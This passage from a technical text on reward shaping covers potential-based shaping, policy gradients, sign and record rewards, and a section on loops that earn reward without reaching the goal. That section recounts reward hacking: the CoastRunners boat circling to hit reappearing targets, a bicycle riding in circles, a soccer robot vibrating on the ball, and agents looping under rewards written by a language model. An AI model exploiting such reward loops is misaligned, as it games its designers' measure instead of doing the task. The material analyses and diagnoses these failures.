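Subtracting can also add noise. If each reading of the error has its own random measurement error, the difference between two readings includes both measurement errors. The difference reward is still less noisy than a reward based on a single reading if the true error varies much more between samples than the measurement error does, as it does here.

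### The value function as a potential

In potential-based shaping, if no potential is left over at the end of the run, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(s(t)). This sum is a baseline, so shaping does not change the expected policy gradient of the task reward. Choosing a potential is therefore equivalent to choosing a baseline, much as Wiewiora showed that shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to using different starting estimates.

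The equivalence breaks down once the learner looks less far ahead than the task requires. Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, made use of this. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the average return of the policy from the same state. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both, so it leaves every advantage unchanged. Now take as the potential an estimate V(s) of the policy's return from each state. The shaped reward becomes

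δ(t) = r + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

This quantity is the *temporal-difference error*, the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than the estimate predicted. Schulman and colleagues add up these shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ, where λ is between 0 and 1:

advantage estimate = δ(t) + γλ · δ(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ(t+2) + …

At λ = 1, the V terms cancel and leave the ordinary return minus the baseline V(s(t)). At λ = 0, only the first step counts. Lower values of λ remove the noise of later actions, but they bias the estimate to the extent that V is wrong. If V is exact, the average δ(t) for an action is its advantage, and shaping has turned the action's delayed effect into an immediate one.

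The detour from the previous section shows how much the choice of V affects what the robot learns. The robot starts at error 1 and must pass through states of error 9 before finishing on the fourth step, which earns a reward of 1. Let γ = 0.9, and first use −E in place of V. The first step of the detour then has a shaped reward of 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.1, while a step of standing still has a shaped reward of 0.1. At λ = 0, the robot learns to stay where it is. At λ = 1, it learns to take the detour, because the discounted shaped rewards total 1.73 for the detour and 1 for standing still forever. Now let V be the true return of a robot that takes the detour, which is 0.729 at the start and 0.81 after one step. The first step of the detour then has a shaped reward of 0 and standing still has −0.07, so the robot learns to take the detour even at λ = 0.

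With no task reward, γ = 1, and V = −E, the shaped rewards are difference rewards and λ acts as the discount factor. Setting λ = 0 gives greedy descent, and λ = 1 gives the gradient of the final error.

### Perturbing the parameters instead of the actions

REINFORCE learns from randomness in the actions. Another method changes the parameters at random and moves them towards the changes that improved the result. Let F(θ) measure how good the parameters θ are, for example −E(T) at the end of a run that uses them. The method draws a vector ε with one independent standard normal number for each parameter, then runs the policy with parameters θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the change.

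The average merit over all such perturbations is a smoothed version of F, and its gradient follows from the same trick that produced REINFORCE. The perturbed parameters φ = θ + σε have a Gaussian distribution centred on θ, and the log of its density is −|φ − θ|² / 2σ² plus a constant. The derivative of this with respect to θ is (φ − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Therefore

gradient of the smoothed merit = average of [F(θ + σε) · ε/σ]

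Each ε averages zero, so the old merit F(θ) can serve as a baseline:

gradient of the smoothed merit = average of [(F(θ + σε) − F(θ)) · ε/σ]

The method multiplies each change in merit by the perturbation that caused it, then averages the results. For small σ, the change in merit is about σ(ε · ∇F), so the average is proportional to ∇F. Averaging over perturbations also smooths F, so the method can be used even when F has no derivative, as when the error is a count of missing parts.

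The baseline matters even more here. With an error of 100 and σ = 0.1, the first formula multiplies each random number in ε by about −1,000. If a typical perturbation changes the error by 1, the second formula multiplies each one by about 10. Some noise remains no matter how small the perturbation is, because every parameter changes at once and the merit measures only their combined effect. With n parameters, the expected squared noise in one sample is about n + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. A policy with 1,000 parameters therefore needs about 1,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

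*Evolution strategies*, in the form common in reinforcement learning, use this estimator directly. They run a population of Gaussian perturbations and move the parameters along the merit-weighted sum, often after replacing each merit with its rank in the population. *Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA) typically gives each parameter a random sign, +1 or −1, instead of a Gaussian number. It compares two runs, one with every parameter moved by a small amount c in the direction of its sign and one with every parameter moved by c in the opposite direction. For each parameter, it then divides the difference in merit by 2c times the parameter's sign. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so this is again a change in merit times a perturbation.

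ALOPEX, the 1974 method that Barto and Sutton related to their own rule, updates each parameter without waiting for an average. The parameter's next change depends on the product of its last change and the last change in payoff, plus some noise, so the method keeps adjusting parameters while it measures the effect. Other perturbation methods use only the sign of the change in merit.

All of these methods judge a run only by its total reward. With γ = 1, difference rewards add up to E(0) − E(T), so rewarding progress at every step gives these methods no advantage over measuring the error at the beginning and end. REINFORCE can use the timing of rewards, but it benefits only if its noise is kept under control. *Policy Gradient Methods* warns that without baselines and without discarding rewards that came before each action, REINFORCE does worse than methods that use only each run's total.

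### When denser rewards speed up learning

Shaping can make a large practical difference even when the best policy stays the same. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, trained a simulated two-legged runner with an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together. Their potential rose as the runner's knees and feet came closer to positions taken from a video of a person running. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as a well-tuned unshaped one, and it was still ahead after 24. They then replaced the video with a weak guide, the unshaped agent after 12 hours of training. The new agent eventually ran more than twice as fast as this guide, but after 12 hours it was only about as fast as the unshaped agent.

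In his doctoral thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) sought a general explanation of what makes a shaping reward speed up learning. His answer is the *reward horizon*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead to identify a good action from the rewards it sees. More precisely, a task has a reward horizon of H if an action that is nearly the best over the next H steps is also nearly the best in the long run. This has to hold only in the states that some near-optimal policy visits.

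Laud analysed a simple algorithm that tries every policy for the next H steps equally often, fixes the best first action, and moves on to the states that follow. The number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with H but doesn't depend on the total number of states. An agent with a short reward horizon can therefore ignore most of a large environment.

Laud's ideal shaping reward, the *opportunity value*, is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential described earlier, the highest return available from each state. It cuts the reward horizon to 1. Added to the task reward, it has the same form as Schulman and colleagues' shaped reward, but uses the best policy's returns instead of the current policy's. As Laud acknowledges, anyone who knew these returns exactly would have almost solved the task already, so in practice a designer has to approximate them, for example with an error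 measure. If the robot can always reduce its error by heading the right way, using −E as the potential also cuts the reward horizon to 1. In the detour task, −E doesn't shorten the horizon, because the detour looks worse than standing still until the fourth step, which is when the task reward would arrive without shaping.

Laud tested the idea with Q-learning on a 100-by-100 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one and a fifth of its moves went in a random direction. He built a series of potentials that gave accurate feedback only every H steps. Learning slowed with each increase in H from 1 to 10. It mostly kept slowing as H rose to 198, though the learning curves for H = 100, 125 and 150 crossed. At H = 198, the agent with shaping learned about as slowly as one without it.

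Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (*Unpacking Reward Shaping*, 2022) proved a related benefit for exploration. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and adds a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. It also has a rough guess Ṽ of the best return from each state, where the true value is at most β times Ṽ. It uses Ṽ to scale the bonus and to cap its own estimates. If even the capped, optimistic estimate of an action is clearly lower than what the agent could get elsewhere, the algorithm soon stops taking that action. It also stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions.

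The main term in their bound on the reward lost during learning grows with the square root of the number of states that remain, rather than of all the states. In simulated mazes, the guess likewise helped a lot in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and half the maze led away from the goal, but much less in a corridor with only one way to go. However, Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by rescaling the true values, and a designer who knows only a distance to the goal may not know β. Their algorithm also uses the guess to direct its exploration, whereas a policy gradient explores through the randomness of its own actions, and a potential that acts only as a baseline doesn't steer it away from half the maze.

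That reliance on its own randomness can also make a policy gradient learn more slowly from a reward that gives partial credit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose one complete output, such as a written answer, for a reward. In the simplest case, each output has its own parameter, which grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, as in one of the paper's experiments, and the policy starts with a probability of 0.001 for the best output and 0.1 for the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.818, so the advantages are 1.818 and 1.618. Although the best output has the larger advantage, the mediocre output's parameter grows 89 times as fast because that output is 100 times as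 likely to be chosen.

The policy therefore first concentrates on the mediocre output, and the probability of the best one falls. Once nearly all the probability is on one output, the gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. If the mediocre output gets the minimum reward instead, the policy moves directly to the best output. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, but they found similar behaviour with sampled gradients.

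Laud's reward horizon can't explain this delay. The policy makes only one decision and receives its full reward immediately, so the horizon is already 1, and the reward ranks all the outputs correctly. Laud's algorithm would avoid the problem here because it tries every option equally often, whereas a policy gradient mostly tries the outputs it already produces often.

The result applies to difference rewards because, with γ = 1, they have the same expected gradient as a final reward of −E(T), which gives partial credit to a run that ends with some error left. If the agent can easily remove half the error but only rarely all of it, it may get stuck at half. Potential-based shaping with the potential set to zero at the end avoids this problem because it leaves the expected gradient of the task reward unchanged. But it also removes the benefit of partial credit, so an agent that never finishes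 the task still has an expected gradient of zero.

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, which is equivalent to using the number of unmet constraints as the error. The other gave 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

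The initial probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better, however. In some runs with one easy and one hard constraint, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. One possible reason, according to the theory, is that a mediocre output need not be a trap if it has enough in common with the best one, because making it more likely then also makes the best output more likely.

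## Loops that earn reward without reaching the goal

With difference rewards and no discounting, an agent that returns to its starting point earns zero total reward for the trip. Many other progress rewards lack this property, so an agent trained on them can earn more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. A simple test identifies these rewards.

### The closed-loop condition

Let F(s, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′. A *closed loop* is a series of moves that ends where it began. Assume for now that the agent can get from any state to any other and that rewards are not discounted. Then F can be written as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for some function Φ of the state, exactly when F adds up to zero around every closed loop.

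One half of the proof is the cancellation from earlier: if F is a difference, the Φ terms cancel around any loop.

For the other half, suppose that the total reward around every loop is zero. Pick any state as the origin, and let Φ(s) be the total reward along some route from the origin to s. This definition works only if all routes to s have the same total. Let P and Q be two such routes, and let R be a route from s back to the origin. P followed by R is a loop, so the total along P is the negative of the total along R. The same is true of Q, so P and Q have the same total. If the agent then moves from s to s′, a route to s plus this move is a route to s′. Therefore Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F(s, s′), which means F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

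Real tasks often break the assumption, because an agent can't return from a finished episode. Two routes to the finish could then earn different totals, and checking loops wouldn't detect the difference. If every episode starts in the same state, a stricter test covers this case by requiring all routes from the start to any given state to earn the same total. The proof is the same, with the start as the origin.

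If a loop earns a positive total reward g, the agent can repeat it k times to earn kg. Without discounting or a time limit, enough laps earn more than any reward for finishing. A loop with a negative total gives the agent no reason to repeat it, but it still means that the reward isn't a difference in potential between states, and it may lead the agent to avoid a route it needs.

In lecture slides titled *Shaping*, Parr (2024) uses the zero-loop condition to motivate the policy-invariance theorem, and states that a generalisation of it is both necessary and sufficient. With γ below 1, one way to generalise it is to require that all loops through a given state are worth the same if the agent repeats them forever. Call this worth W(s). An agent that sets off from s collects F(s, s′) on the first move, and is then going round the same loop from s′. Hence W(s) = F(s, s′) + γW(s′), which rearranges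 to

F(s, s′) = W(s) − γW(s′)

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −W for every move that is part of a loop. The toy robot's potential-based rewards pass the test because circling forever from error 3 and standing still there are both worth 3.

### Counting gains and ignoring losses

The gains-only reward fails the test. One lap of the toy robot's loop, 3→2→1→3, earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. At γ = 0.9, the first lap is worth 1.9 and endless laps are worth 1.9/0.271, or about 7.01, while going straight to the goal is worth 2.71.

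The robot would prefer finishing to looping only if arriving earned a task reward above 5.3. At error 1, finishing earns 1 plus the task reward, while turning back earns nothing now and 0.9 × 7.01 = 6.31 from later laps. The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the task reward would have to exceed 65, whereas below about γ = 0.54 the robot prefers to finish even with no task reward, because later laps are discounted so heavily. Raising γ to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore make it start looping under a reward that previously led it to the goal.

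Klassen gives an undiscounted example with a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move along the line earns -1, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns -1, so the pair earns 1. The bicycle can always increase its total by repeating the pair once more before it finishes, so no policy is best. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the pair earns -2, as it did without the bonus.

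The example simplifies a failure from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the next action the agent takes rather than the best one available. The λ means that each correction also updates the estimates for earlier steps. According to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues' *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model using a reinforcement learning approach* (2026), the goal was 1,000 metres away, and the agent used two neural networks, one to keep its balance and one to steer.

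In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that in their first experiments the agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but was not penalised for moving away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They note that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

Suppose the bicycle earns a reward of 1 for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets about 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and moves the same distance away on the other, so a lap earns about 40 for 126 metres of riding. With a radius of 50 metres, a lap earns about 100 for 314 metres. Both circles earn about 0.32 per metre ridden. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre but stops earning after 1,000 metres, so circling earns more in total only after about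 3.1 kilometres.

An agent that discounts the future even fairly steeply would therefore still do better to ride straight. The missing penalty explains why circling earned reward, but perhaps not why the agent settled on circling. Parr's version of the bicycle story suggests another reason. In that version, the agent gets extra reward for balancing, so if turning towards the goal risks a fall, it may do best to keep circling and collecting that reward.

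The two accounts imply different repairs. Penalising the agent for every metre it loses reduces its progress reward over a full lap to zero, but a reward for staying upright would continue throughout the lap, whatever the distance penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get their bicycle to the goal.

### Events that can happen again

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. Such rewards need not involve distance. Parr describes a robot soccer player that is supposed to score goals. Because a beginner rarely scores, the robot also gets a reward for reaching the ball. It "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly, and never tries to score.

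An agent rewarded for touching the ball can loop in as few as two moves, away from the ball and back. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and each touch 0.1, with γ = 0.99. Touching the ball on every second step forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5. The agent maximizes total discounted reward, so the loop is worth about five immediate goals, even though each touch earns only a tenth as much as a goal. Parr remarks that such rewards are hard to balance. A smaller bonus helps, but at this discount factor it must be below about 0.02 for even a certain, immediate goal to be worth more than endless touches.

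The best-known loop of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent whose boat circled in one spot and kept hitting the same targets as they reappeared, instead of finishing the race.

This reward was never a difference in error, so the problem was not a missing penalty for losing progress. The loop condition still explains the behaviour, because it applies to any reward for moving between states. Whether a path is a loop depends on what the state includes. The boat's state is its position and which targets are standing. Because the targets come back, a lap restores both and earns points. If targets stayed down once hit, the same lap would return the boat to the same position but in a different state, with no targets left there to hit.

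### Rewards written by a language model

Designers now sometimes have a language model write the reward function, and these functions can produce the same kind of loop. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model (Claude Haiku 4.5 in most experiments) a description of a task and asked for a Python function that computes the reward for each step. They then trained an agent on that reward with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The tasks were nine MiniGrid grid worlds, where the agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and four simulated robot tasks.

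One reward function for the DoorKey-8×8 task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The tightest circle on a grid alternates a step forward with a turn. Repeating it forever gives a discounted return of about 1.0 at the study's discount factor of 0.99, as much as a task reward of 1 received immediately. Wang and colleagues call this problem *reward flooding*. It was one of the two faults they found most often, along with misuse of the environment's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the actions.

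Agents with no shaping solved the same task 2.3% of the time, so the 5% doesn't show that the bonus made the agent less successful. The bonus did change the kind of failure, from not learning to learning the wrong thing.

After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program checks whether the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, as would happen if the agent were repeating a loop that earns reward without reaching the goal. The model then receives its code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. It can do this up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes.

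In one example, the model's first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Over an endless episode at γ = 0.99, holding the key earns a discounted total of 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes with this function. The model then replaced the repeated bonus with one for getting farther to the right than before, a form of record reward, and success rose to 67%. Another revision reached 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses, kept the one-time rewards and penalized the agent for standing in one place for more than 60 steps. It reached 99%, but this was measured after the full training run, which was six times as long as the trials.

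The averages over ten runs are less uniform. Four of the grid worlds show the range:

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Longer training doesn't explain the two large gains. Agents trained without shaping for as many episodes as the whole revision process used reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. But the gains may not have come from finding and closing loops. Unlike the first prompt, the revision prompt always included a list of common mistakes, with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. When Wang and colleagues kept this list but removed the specific warnings, the agents still reached 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor.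 With neither the list nor the warnings, they reached 68.6% and 11.5%.

In a stricter comparison, the model received the same advice from the start, along with a full description of the interface. Revision then raised success on DoorKey-8×8 from 79.2% to 94.6%, but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 52.1% to 46.5%. The comparison was repeated with two stronger models, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model in advance not to reward events that can repeat, which takes almost no effort.

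The check for profitable loops also raised false alarms. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched it off, though with only three runs each. The two tasks where a simulated robot learns to run or hop have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the check fired every time. The model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. High reward with low success is a good reason to watch what an agent is doing, but it can't prove that the agent is exploiting a loop, because an agent halfway through learning a task can produce the same numbers.

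### When charging for losses is not enough

The natural way to fix a gains-only reward is to penalize losses too, and this works for the toy robot if losses count as much as gains. If losses count half as much, the robot's lap still earns 2 − 1 = 1. If they count more than gains, the robot stops circling, but the penalty also discourages necessary detours. The earlier robot, for example, has to pass from error 1 through error 9 to reach 0. Without discounting, it loses 8 and then gains 9. If losses count double, the detour earns 9 − 16 = −7, so the robot will stay where it is unless finishing is worth more than 7.

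The robot's sensors must also register when it moves away from the goal. Suppose a robot measures its distance to the goal with a forward-facing camera and is rewarded for the drop in distance between two consecutive readings, but only when both are available. It drives from 3 metres to 1 metre with the goal in view and earns 2. It then turns round and drives back out with the goal behind it, so it gets no penalty. When it faces the goal again, it can repeat the loop and earn another 2, even though the reward is defined as a difference. Comparing the first reading after the gap with the last one before it would subtract the missing 2.

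With γ = 1, if the penalty for increasing the error equals the reward for reducing it by the same amount, each lap earns zero net reward. Extra laps still don't lower the toy robot's total, so it needs another reason to hurry, such as a small penalty per step or discounting. But discounting upsets the exact balance. At γ = 0.9, the lap is worth 0.28 to a robot that starts it at error 3, because the gains come before the loss, and −0.29 to one that starts it at error 1. Finishing is still the better choice from either point, so a loop's total from a single starting point is a poor guide to whether the reward is safe.

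Adding a penalty that matches the reward can create a new problem, as it does for the soccer robot. Suppose the robot gains 0.5 when it gets the ball and loses 0.5 when it gives it up. It can no longer accumulate reward by touching the ball repeatedly, but it also loses 0.5 when it shoots, because shooting gives up the ball. If a shot scores 30% of the time, ends the play and earns 1 for a goal, shooting is worth about 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Keeping the ball forever is worth 0, so the robot never shoots.

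Putting the discount factor into the reward solves this. With a potential of 0.5 for having the ball, each step of keeping it brings a penalty of (1−γ) × 0.5, and these penalties add up to 0.5 over an endless episode. Keeping the ball is then worth −0.5, and shooting is better by 0.3, the value of the chance to score. Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount out in practice. This is often harmless, but here it determines whether the robot shoots.

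Rewarding each event only once, as the best of the model-written rewards did, makes a penalty unnecessary. The agent can't repeat the loop within an episode because the state now records that it has already received the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. Suppose finishing earns 1, and a side room ten steps out of the way gives a bonus of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the value of finishing by less than 10%, so the agent makes the detour in every episode, even if it needs nothing in the room.

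## Rewarding only the sign of the change, or only new records

The difference reward depends on the size of every change in error, and designers often have little confidence in that size. It varies with the units of the error measure and with how far one action moves the agent, and a single faulty sensor reading can make it very large. The sign reward avoids this problem by ignoring size, while the record reward keeps the size but counts only new lows.

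### Why designers drop the size

Caicedo and Lazebnik (2015), in *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find objects, such as cows, in photographs. The agent starts with a box around the whole picture. Eight actions shift, resize or reshape the box, each time by 20% of its current size, until it fits tightly around the object. Progress is measured by overlap, the area the box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A move earns +1 if it increases the overlap and −1 otherwise. A ninth action, the trigger, declares the object found and earns +3 if the overlap is at least 0.6 and −3 otherwise.

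They say they use the sign because the raw differences in overlap are too small for the agent to tell good actions from bad ones. They don't report a comparison with the raw differences, and small size alone is a weak reason, since multiplying every difference by 100 would fix it. Large variation in the differences is harder to fix. A correct move might raise the overlap by 0.2 early in the search and by 0.01 near the end, and no single multiplier makes both comparable in size to a trigger reward of 3.

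A medical system shows the scaling problem more clearly. *Automatic View Planning with Multi-scale Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alansary, Le Folgoc and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent to find standard viewing planes in MRI scans of the brain and heart. Each plane is described by three cosines for its direction and one distance from the origin. The agent changes one angle or the distance at a time, and the reward is the sign of the change in straight-line distance between its four numbers and the correct ones. At the coarsest setting, an action changes an angle by 8 (presumably degrees) or the distance by 4. Turning by 8 degrees changes a cosine by at most about 0.14, so a difference reward would mostly reflect changes in the plane's distance from the origin. The sign reward is the same for a helpful turn as for a helpful shift.

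Both systems worked reasonably well. The box agent scored 46.1 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard detection measure. The best rival that didn't start from a long list of candidate regions scored 40.2, and R-CNN, which did, scored 54.2. The box agent's median successful search took 11 steps. The best MRI agents came within 1.5 to 2 mm of the landmarks in the brain and 4.8 mm in the heart, where the previous best method had an error of 5.7 mm. Neither result measures how much the sign contributed. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) still treats Caicedo and Lazebnik's formulation as the foundation of the field, and it cites later work by König and colleagues in which the choice of reward signal and step penalty substantially affected both learning speed and final accuracy.

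### The direction survives, the length does not

The sign also suffices for the Gaussian perturbation method described earlier, which multiplies each random vector ε by the change in merit it causes. If the perturbation size σ is small and the merit is close to linear over that distance, the change in merit is about σ(g · ε), where g is the gradient of the merit, so the change has the same sign as g · ε.

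Now split ε into a part along g and a part at right angles to it. The part along g is z · g/|g|, where z is a standard normal number, and the sign of g · ε is the sign of z. The other part is independent of z and averages zero. Therefore

average of [sign(g · ε) · ε] = average of |z| · g/|g| = √(2/π) · g/|g| ≈ 0.8 · g/|g|

When the reward is only the sign of the change in merit, the average update points exactly along the gradient, but its length is always about 0.8. With the full change, the average update is σg, which shrinks as the slope flattens near an optimum. With the sign, the designer has to reduce the learning rate by hand, or the parameters will keep jumping back and forth across the optimum. With many parameters, using the sign also takes about π/2 times as many samples, or 57% more, to reach the same relative accuracy.

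In return, the method requires only a comparison showing which of two parameter settings is better. It makes the same updates whether the error is E, E² or log E, and a sensor glitch of size 1,000 has no more effect than one of size 1. These are advantages of *comparison-based optimisation* in general, including evolution strategies that replace each merit with its rank.

Sign-based gradient methods take the sign of each component of an estimated gradient, so a gradient of (10, 1) becomes (1, 1) and its direction changes. Taking the sign of the merit change preserves the direction, but only because the perturbations are Gaussian. If each parameter instead moves by +1 or −1 at random, as in SPSA, the first parameter alone determines whether the merit rises, so the second parameter's average update is zero even though its gradient is nonzero.

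### Two small gains for one large loss

Ignoring the size of the change matters more when the reward applies to each step of an episode. A lap of the toy robot's loop, 3→2→1→3, earns +1, +1 and −1, which violates the closed-loop condition. At γ = 0.9, the first lap is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, and endless laps are worth 1.09/0.271, or about 4.02. Going straight to the goal is worth only 2.71, so the robot circles. The loop is worth more because the reward counts the one large loss the same as each of the two small gains. Finishing would be worth more than circling if the task reward were above about 1.6 or the discount factor were below about 0.81.

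An agent can gain net reward from a loop only if the loop has more improving moves than worsening ones. On a line where every move has the same length, no such loop exists, because an agent that returns to its starting point has crossed each stretch equally often in both directions. The toy robot can gain net reward only because one worsening move undoes two improving ones.

The MRI agent's actions have the same protection within each resolution level. Each action changes one parameter by a fixed amount, and another action exactly reverses it. The squared distance to the correct plane is a sum of one term per parameter, so whether an action helps depends only on the value of the parameter it changes. As long as the agent returns each parameter to its starting value by undoing its changes, every loop contains equal numbers of gains and losses. The box agent lacks this guarantee because its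 steps scale with the box and the effect of one adjustment on the overlap depends on the others.

Both agents could get stuck in repetitive cycles, but this isn't good evidence that cycling earned them net reward. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will repeat itself whenever it sees the same input again, whatever reward it was trained on. Caicedo and Lazebnik gave their agent a record of its last ten actions, which stabilised its searches and raised average precision by about 3 points. Alansary and colleagues end the search when the agent starts to oscillate, then choose the action with the lower Q-value because they noticed that Q-values fall near the target. A sign reward should produce this fall, since an agent close to its target has fewer rewards of +1 left to collect.

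The sign reward also favours slow routes. Suppose the toy robot could jump from error 3 to error 0 in one move. The jump would earn 1, while three single steps earn 2.71, so the robot would jump only if finishing brought a task reward above 9. With the difference reward, the jump earns 3, so the robot would take it even without a task reward. Caicedo and Lazebnik argue that their agent prefers short searches because every unnecessary step brings a penalty. But the penalty applies only to steps that fail to improve the overlap, so the agent can still prefer many small improvements to one large one. The MRI system removes this choice by fixing the step size at each level and moving from coarse steps to fine ones.

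Loops become even easier when the reward ignores the size of the change and also has no penalty for getting worse. *Integrated Path Planning and Tracking Control of Marine Current Turbine* (2021) describes an underwater turbine that changes depth to find stronger currents. The turbine earns a fixed positive reward when a move raises its power and zero when it doesn't. In a steady current, a turbine at the best depth earns nothing by staying there, but it can earn the reward on every second move by leaving and coming back.

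### Gambles

Suppose an action lowers the error by 1 with probability 0.9 and raises it by 20 otherwise. Its expected sign reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, but on average it raises the error by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. On average, a robot that takes this action ten times earns a reward of 8 while its error grows by 11. It avoids the increase of 20 in only about 35% of such runs.

The robot would even choose this gamble over an action that is equally likely to lower the error by 10 or raise it by 1. That action lowers the error by 4.5 on average, but its expected reward is zero. For a single step, the sign reward ranks actions by how much more often they lower the error than raise it, regardless of the amounts.

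The problem can get worse when the agent looks further ahead. A setback that adds 20 units of error brings the robot a penalty of only 1, and the robot can then remove those units, perhaps earning +1 for each. A far-sighted agent can therefore expect the rare disaster to increase its total reward.

Whether ignoring outliers is a strength or a weakness depends on what causes them. The sign reward gives a rise of 20 little weight, which is appropriate if a sensor glitch caused it. But if the robot really has fallen down the stairs, the reward should count all 20, as the difference reward does.

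### Noise on a plateau

Near an optimum, the true changes in error become small, so measurement noise can flip the sign of the measured change. Suppose each reading of the error has noise with standard deviation s, and an action truly lowers the error by 0.1s. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 1.41s, so the sign is correct only about 53% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.056.

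A difference reward is also mostly noise here, but the noise is small compared with earlier rewards. If early steps lowered the error by 100 times s, the noise is about 1.4% of the rewards for those steps. The sign reward is still +1 or −1 at every step, so the noise changes the policy as strongly as real progress did earlier.

Ouyang, Zhao and Wang (2023), in *Simulation and study of maximum power point tracking*, encountered this problem in a controller for a tidal turbine. The rotor speed that produces the most power depends on the speed of the water. The controller uses Q-learning to raise, lower or hold the rotor speed. It receives +1 if the power rises by more than a small threshold, −1 if it falls by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The threshold, or *dead band*, removes most of the rewards caused by measurement error near the maximum.

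With a dead band, an agent can lose ground in steps too small to be penalized, then regain it in one step large enough to earn +1. This loop needs steps of different sizes, which the turbine controller doesn't have. Ouyang and colleagues treat a change inside the dead band as a sign that the controller has found the maximum, but a small change can also mean that the steps are too short.

The tide can change the payoff for reasons unrelated to the last action, a problem that Barto and Sutton identified in 1981. When the water speeds up from 2.9 to 3.0 metres per second, the turbine's maximum output rises from 4,712 to 5,216 watts, so a poor action could still earn +1. In the simulations, the controller instead learned at constant water speeds. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a curve through the best points for 15 speeds and used it to control the turbine in a changing current. The turbine then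 captured a steady 47% or so of the power in the water, while output without a controller settled at around 500 watts. A comparison with no controller can't show whether the sign was a better reward than the change in power itself.

### Paying only for records

Let M(t) be the lowest error so far in the episode, so that the record reward for a step is M(t) − M(t+1). Without discounting, the terms cancel as they do for the difference reward, and the total is

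E(0) − M(T)

This is the starting error minus the lowest error reached. M never rises, so an agent can't go around a loop to be rewarded twice for the same improvement. At γ = 0.9, the toy robot gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from its first lap and nothing from later ones, so the direct route, which gives 2.71, is better.

This reward depends on the agent's history, so the agent needs some memory to predict it. Remembering one extra number, the gap between the current error and the record, is enough. The reward for the next move is then the drop in error minus this gap, or zero if the difference is negative.

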